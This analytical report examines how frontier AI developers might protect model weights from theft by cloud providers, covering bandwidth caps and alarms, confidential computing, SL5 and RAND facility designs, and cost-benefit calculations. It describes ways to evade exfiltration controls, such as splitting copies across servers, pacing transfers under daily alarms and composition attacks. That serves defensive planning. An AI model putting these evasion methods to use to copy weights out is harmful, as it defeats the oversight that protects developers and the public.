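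A speed limit is most useful together with an alarm. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, and the alarm goes off once 10 gigabytes, or 1 per cent, have left without an explanation. At 10 gigabits a second, the alarm sounds after 8 seconds and the thief finishes about 13 minutes later, probably before anyone has worked out what is happening. At 100 megabits a second, it sounds after 13 minutes and leaves about 22 hours to respond. At 1 megabit a second, even Microsoft's monthly report would arrive well before the thief had finished copying the weights.

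A thief can get around limits on individual machines by splitting the copy among them. A hundred servers each sending 1 megabit a second can send the terabyte in 22 hours. The limit therefore has to cover everything that leaves the site, including traffic on the provider's management network. A thief can also spread the copy over time. At 9 gigabytes a day, just under a daily alarm of 10, the terabyte takes 111 days and the reduced copy takes 28. The provider or developer therefore needs a running total over months as well as a daily one.

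These limits must be high enough to let legitimate traffic through. Suppose a site produces a million tokens of text a second, at about four bytes each. That is 32 megabits a second, or a terabyte in just under three days. A 100-megabit limit would leave 68 megabits a second to spare, enough to remove a terabyte of weights in about 33 hours. Images, video and the extra data sent with each answer would require a higher limit. Limits are even harder to set for training, since a developer may have good reasons to move whole copies of the weights between sites. A site that only runs finished models receives weights but seldom has to send them out, so a strict limit on outgoing traffic disrupts its work much less.

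If the limit is a setting in the provider's network equipment, a network administrator can change it. A physically slow link is more robust, though the developer still has to check that there is no second cable. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that a cable's bandwidth caps how much data it can carry even if someone breaks the security rules. RAND's call for hardware-enforced limits at SL4 follows the same logic.

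None of this stops a thief who carries the data out. A pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes. A technician who takes an hour to walk out with one terabyte moves it at an average of 2.2 gigabits a second, 22 times the speed of the 100-megabit link. The defences are encryption, so that the drive holds nothing readable, and physical measures: locked ports, searches at the exit, and an inventory of every storage device that enters or leaves.

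### What encryption hides from an honest guard

Without confidential computing, a provider can scan a running server's memory for malicious software. A TEE prevents this scanning because the hardware cannot distinguish an honest security team from an administrator who wants to copy the weights, so it blocks both.

The developer's own engineers lose visibility too. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, call this an "observability wall". When a program in a confidential virtual machine crashes, production rules forbid engineers from attaching the usual debugging tools or examining a copy of its memory. Attestation covers the code present at launch, so it misses changes an engineer makes by typing new commands into a running system. An intruder could also use the same debugging access to read the weights.

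Bing and colleagues propose dividing the TEE into two parts. A person works in one part with familiar tools, the sensitive data stays in the other, and only information allowed by an agreed policy can pass between them. Their prototype on AMD processors slowed the fine-tuning of language models by less than 5 per cent and data analysis by less than 17 per cent. They designed it for analysts working on someone else's data. A security team might use a similar division to receive warnings without seeing the weights, but the prototype does not demonstrate that.

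Gloria Z argues that monitoring and privacy are compatible if the monitoring happens inside the TEE. She wrote her analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, but it does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. She mainly examines how inspectors could verify an international agreement on AI without reading people's conversations. In her design, the program that runs the model also applies the safety filters and writes a summary of each job to a tamper-evident log. An inspector reviews the program's code, then uses attestation to confirm that this exact program is running.

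To guard against theft, the attested program could count the data it sends out and stop at a set limit. The provider could verify that the counter was running without seeing anything else. But the counter would cover only that program. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can start a second virtual machine beside the first, with neither visible to the other. So even with attestations from every approved machine, an unapproved one could be running.

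She illustrates the problem with a data centre of 10,000 GPUs. If 1 per cent of its computing power escaped the inspectors, that share could perform about 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed. A thief needs far less, because one unmonitored machine with a network connection is enough to send out a copy of the weights.

Several signals outside the TEE can still be observed despite encryption. One proposal is to compare them with one another, so that a dishonest operator would have to falsify all of them consistently.

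| Signal | What it can reveal about theft | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network metering | Unusual volumes or destinations | The content; encrypted weights look like any other encrypted traffic |
| Power draw | Work on machines that should be idle | A copy that takes little computing; Gloria Z is unsure how much detail this signal can give |
| Attestation | A changed program or configuration | Machines that nobody asked to attest; forged signatures |
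| Performance counters, which tally a chip's low-level operations | Activity that does not match the declared work | Theft by other means; the counters can themselves leak secrets from a TEE |
| Badge records and cameras | Visits that no repair explains | Remote access |

Some of the conflict remains, because more detailed performance counters help both an honest guard and a host trying to infer what the TEE is doing.

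Gloria Z also describes random checks. In one, a GPU has to complete a calculation that it can finish in time only if the right weights are already in its memory. This shows that a copy is where it should be, but it cannot rule out a second copy elsewhere. In another, which is better suited to detecting theft, all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway and an inspector picks packets at random. The operator then has to prove that each selected packet belongs to a declared job by running that job again.

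A terabyte fills about 670 million packets of 1,500 bytes. If the inspector checked one packet in 100 million, the chance of missing every stolen packet would be about 0.1 per cent. For a copy a quarter of the size, the chance would be about 19 per cent. Checking one packet in 10 million would be ample for the smaller copy. The calculation assumes that the thief uses the monitored gateway and that the operator can reproduce an honest answer exactly. According to Gloria Z, researchers have tried such methods with a small model in a processor's TEE and still need to test them on frontier models.

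Even with encryption, the provider can therefore still watch its doors, administrators and cables. It can no longer search for an intruder inside the developer's own software, so the developer has to take over that job.

### Providers as intermediaries for regulators

Some researchers want providers to watch their customers on the public's behalf as well. Heim and colleagues propose that governments give compute providers, their term for companies that supply large-scale computing power, four roles in the regulation of frontier AI:

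- **Secure.** Protect the weights and other valuable information with physical and digital safeguards, which the law could require.
- **Record.** Keep basic information about who uses large amounts of computing power, and how much.
- **Verify.** Check customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a job is training or inference.
- **Enforce.** Restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

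They compare this to the duties of banks, which must identify their customers and watch for illicit payments. A regulator can deal with a few large providers more easily than with every company that might train a powerful model. Heim and colleagues think providers can estimate the type and size of a job from information they mostly already have. But providers cannot check what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to its code and data. With more research, confidential computing might let a customer prove such facts without revealing the rest.

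The proposal mainly concerns the oversight of developers, but parts of it would also hinder weight theft. A thief who has copied a frontier model needs many accelerators to run it at scale, and may try to rent them. A provider that knows who its customers are has a better chance of refusing the thief, or of helping investigators afterwards. Knowing its customers can also help the provider refuse or identify an attacker who opens an account to attack a neighbouring customer. Identity checks do little against a state with its own data centres.

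Under Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend this to American customers using frontier levels of computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, although the proposed rule also drew on a 2021 order about malicious cyber activity. The proposal is an example of what a government could require, but developers can't yet rely on it for protection.

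If the provider is the thief, all four roles fail together, because the same company secures the weights, keeps the records, checks the facts and decides whether to act. Heim and colleagues say that a company should not escape the rules by classifying its own computing as internal. In principle, this would require Google to record a large job that ran a stolen copy of Claude, but someone outside Google would have to check the record.

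### What a competitor learns by watching

A developer may also object that these duties give a rival a better view of its work. A host could use traffic, power use and bills to estimate when a training run started, how large it was, when a new model was about to appear and how fast demand was growing. These estimates would be commercially valuable to Google or SpaceX even if neither accessed the weights. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the concentrated market for computing has raised competition concerns. They expect their proposals to have little effect on those concerns, since the rules would apply only to very large users and providers, but they leave a detailed analysis to others.

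The small number of companies affected does little to reassure Anthropic, because rivals most want to know the plans of the largest users of computing power. But a host already has most of this information for billing, so a duty to keep it mainly makes it more organised, and perhaps available to more staff. The objection is much stronger against verification that covers the developer's code, training data or safety tests, which a host does not otherwise see.

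A developer can reduce the problem by having its contract require the host's security team to keep the monitoring records away from the staff who build the host's own models, use them only to investigate incidents and delete them after an agreed period. The host's executives could break these promises too. For the most revealing records, the developer could pay an independent firm to run the monitoring and pass only alarms to the host. That firm would then know where the weights are and what normal traffic looks like, so the developer would have to vet it as carefully as its own staff.

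## Moving the weights to a dedicated facility

A developer that does not want a competitor to run or watch its machines can move the weights from the provider's ordinary cloud regions to a building that serves no other customer. The developer may own the building, lease it, or pay another firm to operate it, as Anthropic does under Anthropic Direct.

Moving the weights to a dedicated facility rules out some attackers, because no other customer runs code on the site's hardware and the developer can replace the provider's control plane with its own. The developer can also trace every cable, install its own cameras, and configure its key service to reject attestations from any processor outside the building. How much the move protects against people at a provider depends on who runs the site.

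| Actor | The developer runs the site | Another firm runs the site |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | Works for the developer, which can vet and supervise the person | Works for the operator; the developer can demand vetting and an escort |
| Administrator of host software; control-plane staff | Work for the developer | Work for the developer if it leases only space and power; otherwise for the operator |
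| Executive who orders theft | Has no authority over anyone on site | Can give orders to the operator's staff, perhaps including the guards |
| Outsider who has compromised the provider | Has to break into the developer instead | May reach the badge, power and cooling systems |
| Provider acting under a state order | The state has to approach the developer | The operator can admit the state's agents to the building, but may hold nothing readable |

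Moving to a dedicated facility gives the developer more insiders of its own, because its employees take over jobs that the provider's staff used to do. The developer also loses the warnings a large provider can draw from attacks on its other customers. And it still depends on the companies that build the site, make the chips and deliver the parts. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US Commerce Department map these supply chains and discourage the purchase of components from China, a job too large for a single developer.

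### The attacker in the SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer would need to withstand the strongest attackers. It is at version 0.1 and was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. SL5 is RAND's highest security level, and the assumed attacker is RAND's OC5 class, about 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion.

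The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a developer to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. They do not list a cloud host among the attackers, but a site that can keep out a leading state should also keep out Google's management, provided Google's staff do not work inside it.

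The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, a former chief information security officer of Google Cloud, and Jason Clinton, who answered Habryka for Anthropic. According to the draft, being listed does not imply endorsement. The 4 June update of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls, the same number as the March version.

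### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The draft calls for an "air-gapped" network, one with no connection to any outside network, where the developer trains, studies and uses its most sensitive models. The network can include several sites, even city offices, if each meets the same building rules. Two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, protect every link between sites, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

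Within this network, the weights stay in smaller areas called weight enclaves. Any system that needs direct access to the weights has to run in an enclave, and only tested and signed code may run there. Engineers may not type new commands into a running system. Less restricted experiments, including those that AI models write, run elsewhere on the isolated network.

Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output that has to leave.

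They don't specify the size of the cap. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the developer wants a thief to need at least a year to send them out. The cap would then be 16 trillion bits divided by 31.5 million seconds, or about 0.5 megabits a second. At four bytes a token, the enclave could produce about 16,000 tokens a second. That might be enough for a research department, but it is less than a fiftieth of the output of a site that produces a million tokens a second for customers. A thief who first shrank the weights to a quarter of their size could send them out in about three months.

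Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. The developer can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combine results before they leave the enclave. The strongest model can also send out only the plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside the enclave then carry it out.

Data that exceeds the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. This makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of exchanging updates once a day by courier, but they call it speculative and admit that such training may be infeasible. Anthropic, which spreads its work over several hosts, would have to change a great deal to train under these rules.

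Even an air-gapped network has ways in and out. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to such networks among the possible attacks, along with "leaked emanations", the faint signals equipment gives off as it works. Training data also has to enter from outside. The draft requires the developer to hold all this data in a separate area and screen it for content meant to corrupt a model, but acknowledges that the best available screening cannot stop a sophisticated attacker.

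### Who may enter the building

Thiergart and colleagues borrow their building requirements from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms where people handle classified information. Every computer on the isolated network must be in a "Red Zone", a space with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, normally no windows, and no wireless devices. People must prove their identity to enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Shielding keeps radio signals inside the zone, and the racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, strong enough to reduce a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

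The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances. At the two highest levels, the developer also interviews the candidate and people who know them. The developer repeats the screening every 13 months for custodians and every 18 months for staff at the lowest level. It also monitors custodians' activity most closely.

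Only custodians may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A custodian must escort everyone else, including a vendor's technician, throughout their visit, and staff log everything they do. Sensitive operations on the weights or their keys also need the approval of two people, at least one of them a custodian.

These rules protect against a malicious technician far better than an ordinary data centre's badge system does, because anyone fitting an interposer would have to do it in front of an escort. The escort still has to recognise that the part does not belong there, and ProPublica found that Microsoft's digital escorts often lacked this kind of knowledge. The two-person rule also fails if both people take part in the theft.

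### Where hardware and vetting fall short

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that today's accelerators do not meet their requirements. They want a chip that controls access to its own memory, so that it can shut out its host server even if an attacker controls that server. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification instead depend on a TEE in the main processor, so an attack such as TEE.fail weakens the accelerator's protection too.

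The draft also requires tamper protection wherever the chip holds unencrypted data, including its memory and the cores that do the arithmetic. The chip should detect an attempt to open it and might respond by erasing its secrets. But accelerator makers, like Intel and AMD, treat physical attacks as out of scope.

Signed software does not solve the whole problem either. A compromised server could copy the weights out by running approved operations in an unapproved order. Thiergart and colleagues call this a "composition attack" and see two promising defences. In a research design called Ascend-CC, the accelerator's firmware checks the sequence of tasks, and the main processor is not trusted at all. Alternatively, the developer can merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that they leak nothing, alone or in combination. This does not require the chip maker's help, but it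 makes the software more complicated.

Chip makers have to build in most of these features before they send a design to the factory, so a developer that waits for the finished chip can no longer influence its design. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

Private vetting also falls short, because a company cannot use the records and legal powers behind a government clearance. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the closest the private sector can feasibly come to a clearance, and doubt they are enough against a leading state. Developers may need classified contracts, access to government information or new laws. Privacy rules in California and Illinois may restrict how companies monitor staff, and it is unclear how to screen foreign employees to an equivalent standard.

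It is also unclear how far the building's certification could be trusted. Under the draft, the chief security officer or a site security manager approves the building, whereas a government facility would need official accreditation. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, part of the June update, still includes the question of whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

### What the draft requires of outside operators

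Data-centre operators helped to develop the draft, but none of its purchasing and supply-chain controls addresses an operator as such. Most concern hardware. Several would still apply to an operator because it is a supplier:

- The developer keeps an inventory of its direct suppliers, with the products or services that each provides and how critical they are.
- It continuously assesses all suppliers against the same criteria for security and trustworthiness. NIST's accompanying text includes foreign ownership and control among the risks to review.
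- Suppliers pass the security terms of their contracts on to their subcontractors.
- Outside staff who develop hardware or critical components go through screening and receive a sensitivity level.

NIST's catalogue has a separate control for outside services, SA-9, under which providers must meet the customer's security requirements and the customer must monitor whether they do. Thiergart and colleagues do not adapt SA-9 for AI facilities, but they say most controls from existing high-security baselines will also be necessary. SA-9 therefore probably applies in its general form.

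If the developer regards the operator as a possible thief, it therefore needs to settle by contract whether the operator's guards can open the inner doors, who may enter during a fire, and which company employs the manager who certifies the site. An operator's executive with authority over that manager could deliberately approve a weakness. The operator would also normally run power, cooling and fire suppression, and the task force has not yet decided how to separate these systems between secure areas.

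The draft is much more specific about chip makers. The purchase contract has to list the accelerator's security features, and the developer tests a sample before it accepts delivery. The tests check that the server cannot read the chip's protected memory, that attestations are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

The chip must accept only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. This stops an intruder from installing altered firmware, but the manufacturer could still sign firmware that disables the other protections. A developer that moved Google's TPUs into its own building would no longer depend on Google's guards or administrators, but it would probably still depend on Google's signing keys.

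### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND proposed a narrower facility in August 2026. Its secure inference data centre is also designed to meet SL5, but it would only run models the developer has already trained. The design starts from the few functions such a site needs and leaves out everything else, down to the level of circuits.

The design divides the site into strictly separated partitions, so an intruder who breaks into one does not automatically reach the rest. Data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction, connect parts of the system. RAND also wants formal verification of the protocols that govern exchanges between partitions, meaning a mathematical proof that the design obeys its written rules.

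A diode that only lets data in would protect the weights almost perfectly, but nobody would receive an answer from the model. An inference site therefore also needs an outgoing path, and a one-way link does not distinguish an answer from a piece of the weights. The partitions and protocols must ensure that only answers reach that path. A formal proof can show that the design does this, but not that the rules it checks cover every danger or that the factory built the circuit as designed.

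RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Their limits on connections, software and access make them unsuitable for general use. A company that updates its model's software every week or lets the model search the web on customers' behalf would find them very hard to use.

In March, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young made similar but in some ways stricter choices in their slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). The slides describe a site with fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and as few people as possible, whose users have to accept delays and intermittent service. Comer and Young found "limited upside" in the usual approach of adding security controls to a general-purpose system, and preferred to think of the data centre as a factory that makes one product.

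| | SL5 draft standard | RAND's inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
| Connections | None to outside networks; encrypted links between the developer's own sites | Limited, with one-way links |
| Software | Only signed code beside the weights; freer experiments elsewhere on the isolated network | Fixed |
| Main obstacle | Accelerators and private vetting are not yet good enough | The restrictions rule out most ordinary services |
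| When it could exist | 2028 or 2029, if preparation starts now | RAND says developers can build it now |

RAND's optimism and the task force's worries about hardware conflict less than they seem to, because RAND's facility would do much less. RAND calls for detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so its claim that proven technology is sufficient is a judgement about components that no working site has yet confirmed.

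Neither design protects other copies of the weights in Amazon's or Microsoft's ordinary data centres. A dedicated facility is therefore most useful for an unreleased model, or for a separate version that the developer supplies only to a government.

### Standards written for other kinds of data centre

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used security standards were not written for AI training. A developer that asks an operator for an established security certificate may therefore still need to design some rules of its own, although the standards remain useful for the ordinary parts of a data centre.

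| Standard | What it assumes | What a dedicated AI facility also needs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST's general frameworks | Company computing systems and traditional data centres | Rules for weights and saved training states, and ways to detect theft inside a cluster of accelerators |
| NIST SP 800-223 and SP 800-234 | Supercomputers for scientific research | Adaptation to AI hardware, software and storage |
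| NIST SP 800-239, a draft | An AI computing environment that can exchange data with outside systems | Rules for the site, building, power, cooling, suppliers and staff |
| ICD 705 | Rooms for classified government information | Additions for AI data centres, and perhaps an updated directive |

Traditional standards focus on traffic that enters or leaves the data centre, where a firewall can inspect it. But during training, most traffic passes between accelerators inside the building, at speeds that ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to handle. The accelerator network also has no obvious place to put an inspection device.

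Existing standards also don't cover checkpoints thoroughly enough. These are copies of the unfinished model that a developer saves during training so that it can resume after a fault. They are portable, so their storage needs the same protection as the final weights. The systems that manage the servers' hardware are another weak point, because an intruder who takes them over can spread through the whole cluster.

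The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from a strong general standard such as SP 800-53 and adding requirements for AI, which is how the SL5 Task Force has proceeded. Its analysis assumes a site with one owner and one tenant, used for training models. A leased building or a site that serves customers would need further analysis.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the July draft of NIST SP 800-239, adapts NIST's earlier work on supercomputers to AI data centres. It divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and identifies where the risks differ from a supercomputer's. Its storage zone may fetch documents from outside and share models with other organisations, which would break the SL5 draft's rules.

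SP 800-239 also covers only the computing environment. A related NIST project will cover the building, its power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff. Until then, the draft offers little help against a technician or a landlord, who are among the main people a developer worries about when someone else runs the building. Public comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026. The programme for a NIST workshop in July included the SL5 draft and RAND's work on SL3 (NIST, 2026), so later guidance may draw on both.

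### Whether a developer could build one in time

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals and deadlines for its safety work, Anthropic wrote on 5 May 2026 that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. Anthropic is one of the companies that would have to work in such a network.

Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of its "moonshot" security research by 15 May. It moved the deadline to 30 September to put the resources into a long list of smaller security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It aims to complete most of these by July 2027. It still intended to finish the first phase and hoped to gain a "more confident and grounded view" from it. The May roadmap predates the September deadline, so it does not show whether Anthropic finished the work or changed its mind.

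Anthropic did not explain its scepticism, and as a developer it has a commercial interest in avoiding rules that would slow its research. Its view is still compatible with the task force's schedule, since the one to two years after May 2026 end in mid-2028, around the start of the period in which the task force hopes SL5 will become possible.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, a year or more before an SL5 site might open. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that runs the task force, similarly concludes that on the default path, developers will probably automate AI research before anyone achieves SL5.

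Thiergart described the practical obstacles in her May 2025 talk, *Security*. US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and many of its technical staff are not US citizens. The strict separation of information common in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. Few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The 2026 draft eases this last problem by letting city offices join the isolated network, though each office must then meet the same building rules. Thiergart also asked whether developers could run models for users at SL5 at all. RAND's design suggests they could, for a small number of users who accept its restrictions.

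Neither the SL5 draft nor RAND's summary of its design gives a construction cost or building time. The draft says only that developers have to plan buildings, hardware and staff years ahead. A developer that wants the option in 2028 therefore has to choose sites and negotiate with chip makers well before it knows whether it will need the facility.

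## Choosing an arrangement: a worked example

Suppose an invented developer, Tarn, serves one model from three cloud providers and pays each of them $1 billion a year. Tarn doesn't yet have a dedicated site, so it has to decide how far to trust the hosts it already uses. It considers three arrangements for each host:

- **A, a trusted host.** The host's software can read the weights in memory. Tarn relies on a contract, audits and shared monitoring.
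- **B, the same host with TEEs.** Tarn holds the keys and releases them only to attested hardware. The contract and audits stay, but the host can no longer scan the memory of Tarn's servers for intruders.
- **C, a dedicated facility.** Tarn runs its own site in place of the host's capacity.

Every input below is an assumption. Nobody has a record of past thefts from which to estimate the chance of one, and no public source gives the cost of a facility like C. Amounts are per host per year.

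| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance that someone attempts a theft | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Assumed chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Assumed loss from a successful theft | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Assumed cost of slower computing | None | $50 million | None |
| Assumed cost of extra staff, key service or building | None | $20 million | $380 million |
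| Assumed cost of lost monitoring | None | $20 million | $20 million |
| *Result: expected loss from theft* | $200 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| *Result: expected loss plus extra costs* | $200 million | $170 million | $420 million |

Tarn arrives at the $50 million by assuming that TEEs slow the machines by 5 per cent. It allows $20 million for lost monitoring because it assumes that an intruder in its own software is more likely to escape notice, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a theft. In C, the same allowance covers the loss of warnings from a large provider and the extra insiders Tarn has to employ. Tarn counts the full $20 billion loss because liability caps would leave most of it uncovered.

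### The rule and its break-even point

B is better than A if it prevents more loss than it costs:

*chance of an attempt × loss × fall in the chance of success > extra cost of B*

For Tarn, the left side is 0.02 × $20 billion × 0.30, or $120 million. The right side is $90 million, including the lost monitoring, so B is better by $30 million.

Tarn has little idea whether 2 per cent is right, so the break-even chance is more useful. Dividing the extra cost by the other two terms gives $90 million ÷ ($20 billion × 0.30), or 1.5 per cent. Tarn then only has to judge whether an attempt at each host is more or less likely than that.

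The next table varies one input at a time. The last column shows when B stops being worthwhile if the chance of an attempt stays at 2 per cent.

| Input | Assumed | Break-even chance with a lower value | Break-even chance with a higher value | A is better if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | $20 billion | 5.0% at $5 billion | 0.6% at $100 billion | below $14 billion |
| Fall in the chance of success | 30 points | 4.5% at 10 points | 1.0% at 45 points | below 22.5 points |
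| Slowdown | 5% | 0.8% at 1% | 4.0% at 20% | above 8% |
| Staff and key service | $20 million | 1.3% at $5 million | 2.2% at $60 million | above $50 million |
| Lost monitoring | 0.1 points | 1.2% at zero | 2.8% at 0.5 points | above 0.25 points |

Two of these limits are close to realistic values. CloakLM reports a delay of 10 to 20 per cent from confidential computing, which would favour A, though other measurements are much lower. The loss also shrinks as better models appear. If Tarn's model halves in value in a year, the loss falls to $10 billion and B no longer pays for itself.

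Assuming a larger loss from theft strengthens the case for B only up to a point, because the expected loss from giving up monitoring also rises. If the chance of an attempt is below about 1 in 300, B increases the total risk of theft, however much the weights are worth.

Developers do accept large computing overheads for safety. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its own models adds about 20 per cent to computing overhead. That monitoring watches for misbehaviour by the models, so the figure is not evidence of how much a TEE slows them. But it suggests that a developer that took theft by a host seriously might accept a 5 per cent slowdown.

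### Where the benefit comes from

The 2 per cent combines several kinds of attacker, and B works much better against some than others. Tarn assumes the following split.

| Attacker | Assumed chance of an attempt | Assumed chance of success under A | Assumed chance of success under B | Yearly loss that B prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 0.4% | 25% | 20% | $4 million |
| Administrator of host software or control-plane staff | 0.6% | 60% | 10% | $60 million |
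| Outsider who has compromised the host | 0.8% | 45% | 15% | $48 million |
| Host's executive, or a state order | 0.2% | 90% | 70% | $8 million |

Half of B's benefit comes from stopping administrators. B does little against a technician or an executive, because current servers' TEEs do not resist physical attack.

Tarn's figure for executives is lower than Habryka's guess, which is about 6 per cent for any of three hosts, or roughly 2 per cent each. Using Habryka's figure would raise the loss that B prevents from $120 million to $192 million. A developer that shares Habryka's view of the hosts should therefore choose B even if it costs much more.

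### Three hosts at 2 per cent each

If the hosts are independent, the chance of no attempt at any of the three in a year is 0.98³, so the chance of at least one is about 5.9 per cent. Over five years, it is about 26 per cent.

The risks at the three hosts are probably not independent. All three may use the same Nvidia software or Intel processors, so one flaw could let an outsider into each of them. A government could send orders to all three on the same day. A successful launch makes the weights a more tempting target at every host, and Tarn may use one administrator account or one key service for all its hosts.

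If a single cause lay behind every attempt, the attempts would always happen together, and the yearly chance of at least one would be only 2 per cent. But Tarn would have no safe host to move to when they happened. The hosts can also influence one another in ways that raise the 2 per cent, for example if executives at one learn that another stole a model and escaped punishment.

### A model that could automate AI research

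Now suppose Tarn trains a second model that could do the work of a whole AI research team. It plans to keep this model at one site and use it mainly for its own research. Tarn changes three assumptions:

- The chance of an attempt rises from 2 to 10 per cent, because leading states want the model.
- The chance of success rises to 90 per cent under A, 70 per cent under B and 20 per cent under C, because those states have far better equipment and people.
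- The loss rises to $100 billion. Tarn's own loss is $30 billion, and the other $70 billion is a placeholder for harm to everyone else.

The other costs stay the same, except that lost monitoring rises to $100 million in line with the loss.

| Expected loss plus extra costs, per year | Commercial model | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| A | $200 million | $9.0 billion |
| B | **$170 million** | $7.2 billion |
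| C | $420 million | **$2.5 billion** |

None of these changes alone makes C the best choice. If Tarn raises only the loss or only the chance of an attempt, B remains narrowly ahead. If it raises only the attackers' chances of success, A becomes the cheapest, because attackers then defeat B so often that the encryption isn't worth its cost. Any two of the changes together make C the best choice.

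Once all three apply, C would still be the cheapest if either the chance of an attempt or the loss were fourteen times smaller. The cost of being unable to use the model freely is a more realistic reason to reject C. If isolation cost Tarn more than about $4.7 billion a year in lost sales and slower research, B would be cheaper.

Tarn may also be unable to choose C in time. A site that meets SL5 is unlikely to open before 2028, and the model could exist sooner. Until such a site opens, Tarn could use B at a single host, with as few copies and users as possible, or postpone training the model. Postponing would not weaken security, but it would put Tarn at a large disadvantage to its competitors. The table does not include this option.

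### What the calculation cannot handle

The probability for the commercial model is unknown, but a plausible range might be 0.2 to 10 per cent, which includes the break-even point of 1.5 per cent. The calculation therefore can't settle Tarn's choice, but Tarn can use it to compare the two possible mistakes. If the true chance is 0.2 per cent, choosing B wastes $78 million a year. If it is 10 per cent, choosing A costs an extra $510 million. A cautious developer might pay for B on those grounds alone. Multiplying by invented probabilities can still give a false sense of precision, especially when estimating the chance of an executive's decision, which may depend on one person's character.

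**Harm to third parties.** If Tarn counted only its own $30 billion, it would abandon C for the research model once isolation cost about $1.2 billion a year. Counting harm to others raises that limit to $4.7 billion. A company that answers to its shareholders may stop at the lower figure. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Several of them work for Irregular, which disclosed that it could benefit from the paper's recommendations, but the gap between Tarn's two limits is a good reason for such investment.

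The $70 billion figure is also a poor substitute for a judgement about deaths. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* avoids converting deaths into dollars by using separate measures of severe harm: more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or losses, from a single incident.

The rule treats the chance of an attempt at each host as fixed, but attackers may adapt. Suppose Tarn uses B at two hosts and A at the third. If attackers do not react, the yearly chance of a successful theft falls from about 3 per cent to 1.8 per cent, ignoring any loss of monitoring. If they all turn to the third host, the chance returns to about 3 per cent, and Tarn has paid for B twice without gaining any protection.

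Attackers can also recruit the developer's own staff, and they have more reason to do so when the developer keeps its hosts from accessing the weights. The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that in October 2026, the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven and does not concern weights.

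### Trusting the provider for some jobs only

A better arrangement for Tarn's commercial model starts from B and uses the host wherever the host makes a good guard.

| The provider's job | How far Tarn trusts it | What Tarn does |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the building | As a partner, with checks | Puts its own cameras on the racks and requires an escort for repairs |
| Running the network | As a partner, with checks | Has an independent firm meter the outgoing links |
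| Supplying and replacing servers | As a partner, with checks | Lists each approved processor and rejects attestations from any other |
| Administering the host software | As a possible attacker | Runs the weights only in a TEE |
| Managing keys | As a possible attacker | Runs its own key service elsewhere |
| Selling access to the model | As a partner | Keeps the serving software and the weights in its own account |

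Suppose these extra checks cost $10 million a year at each host. Tarn assumes that they cut a technician's chance of success from 20 to 5 per cent and an outsider's from 15 to 10 per cent, and recover half of the lost monitoring. The checks then save $30 million, or $20 million after their own cost, which reduces B's total from $170 million to $150 million. Most of the gain comes from work that the provider's guards and network staff already do, so Tarn would lose that part if it treated the whole company as an enemy.

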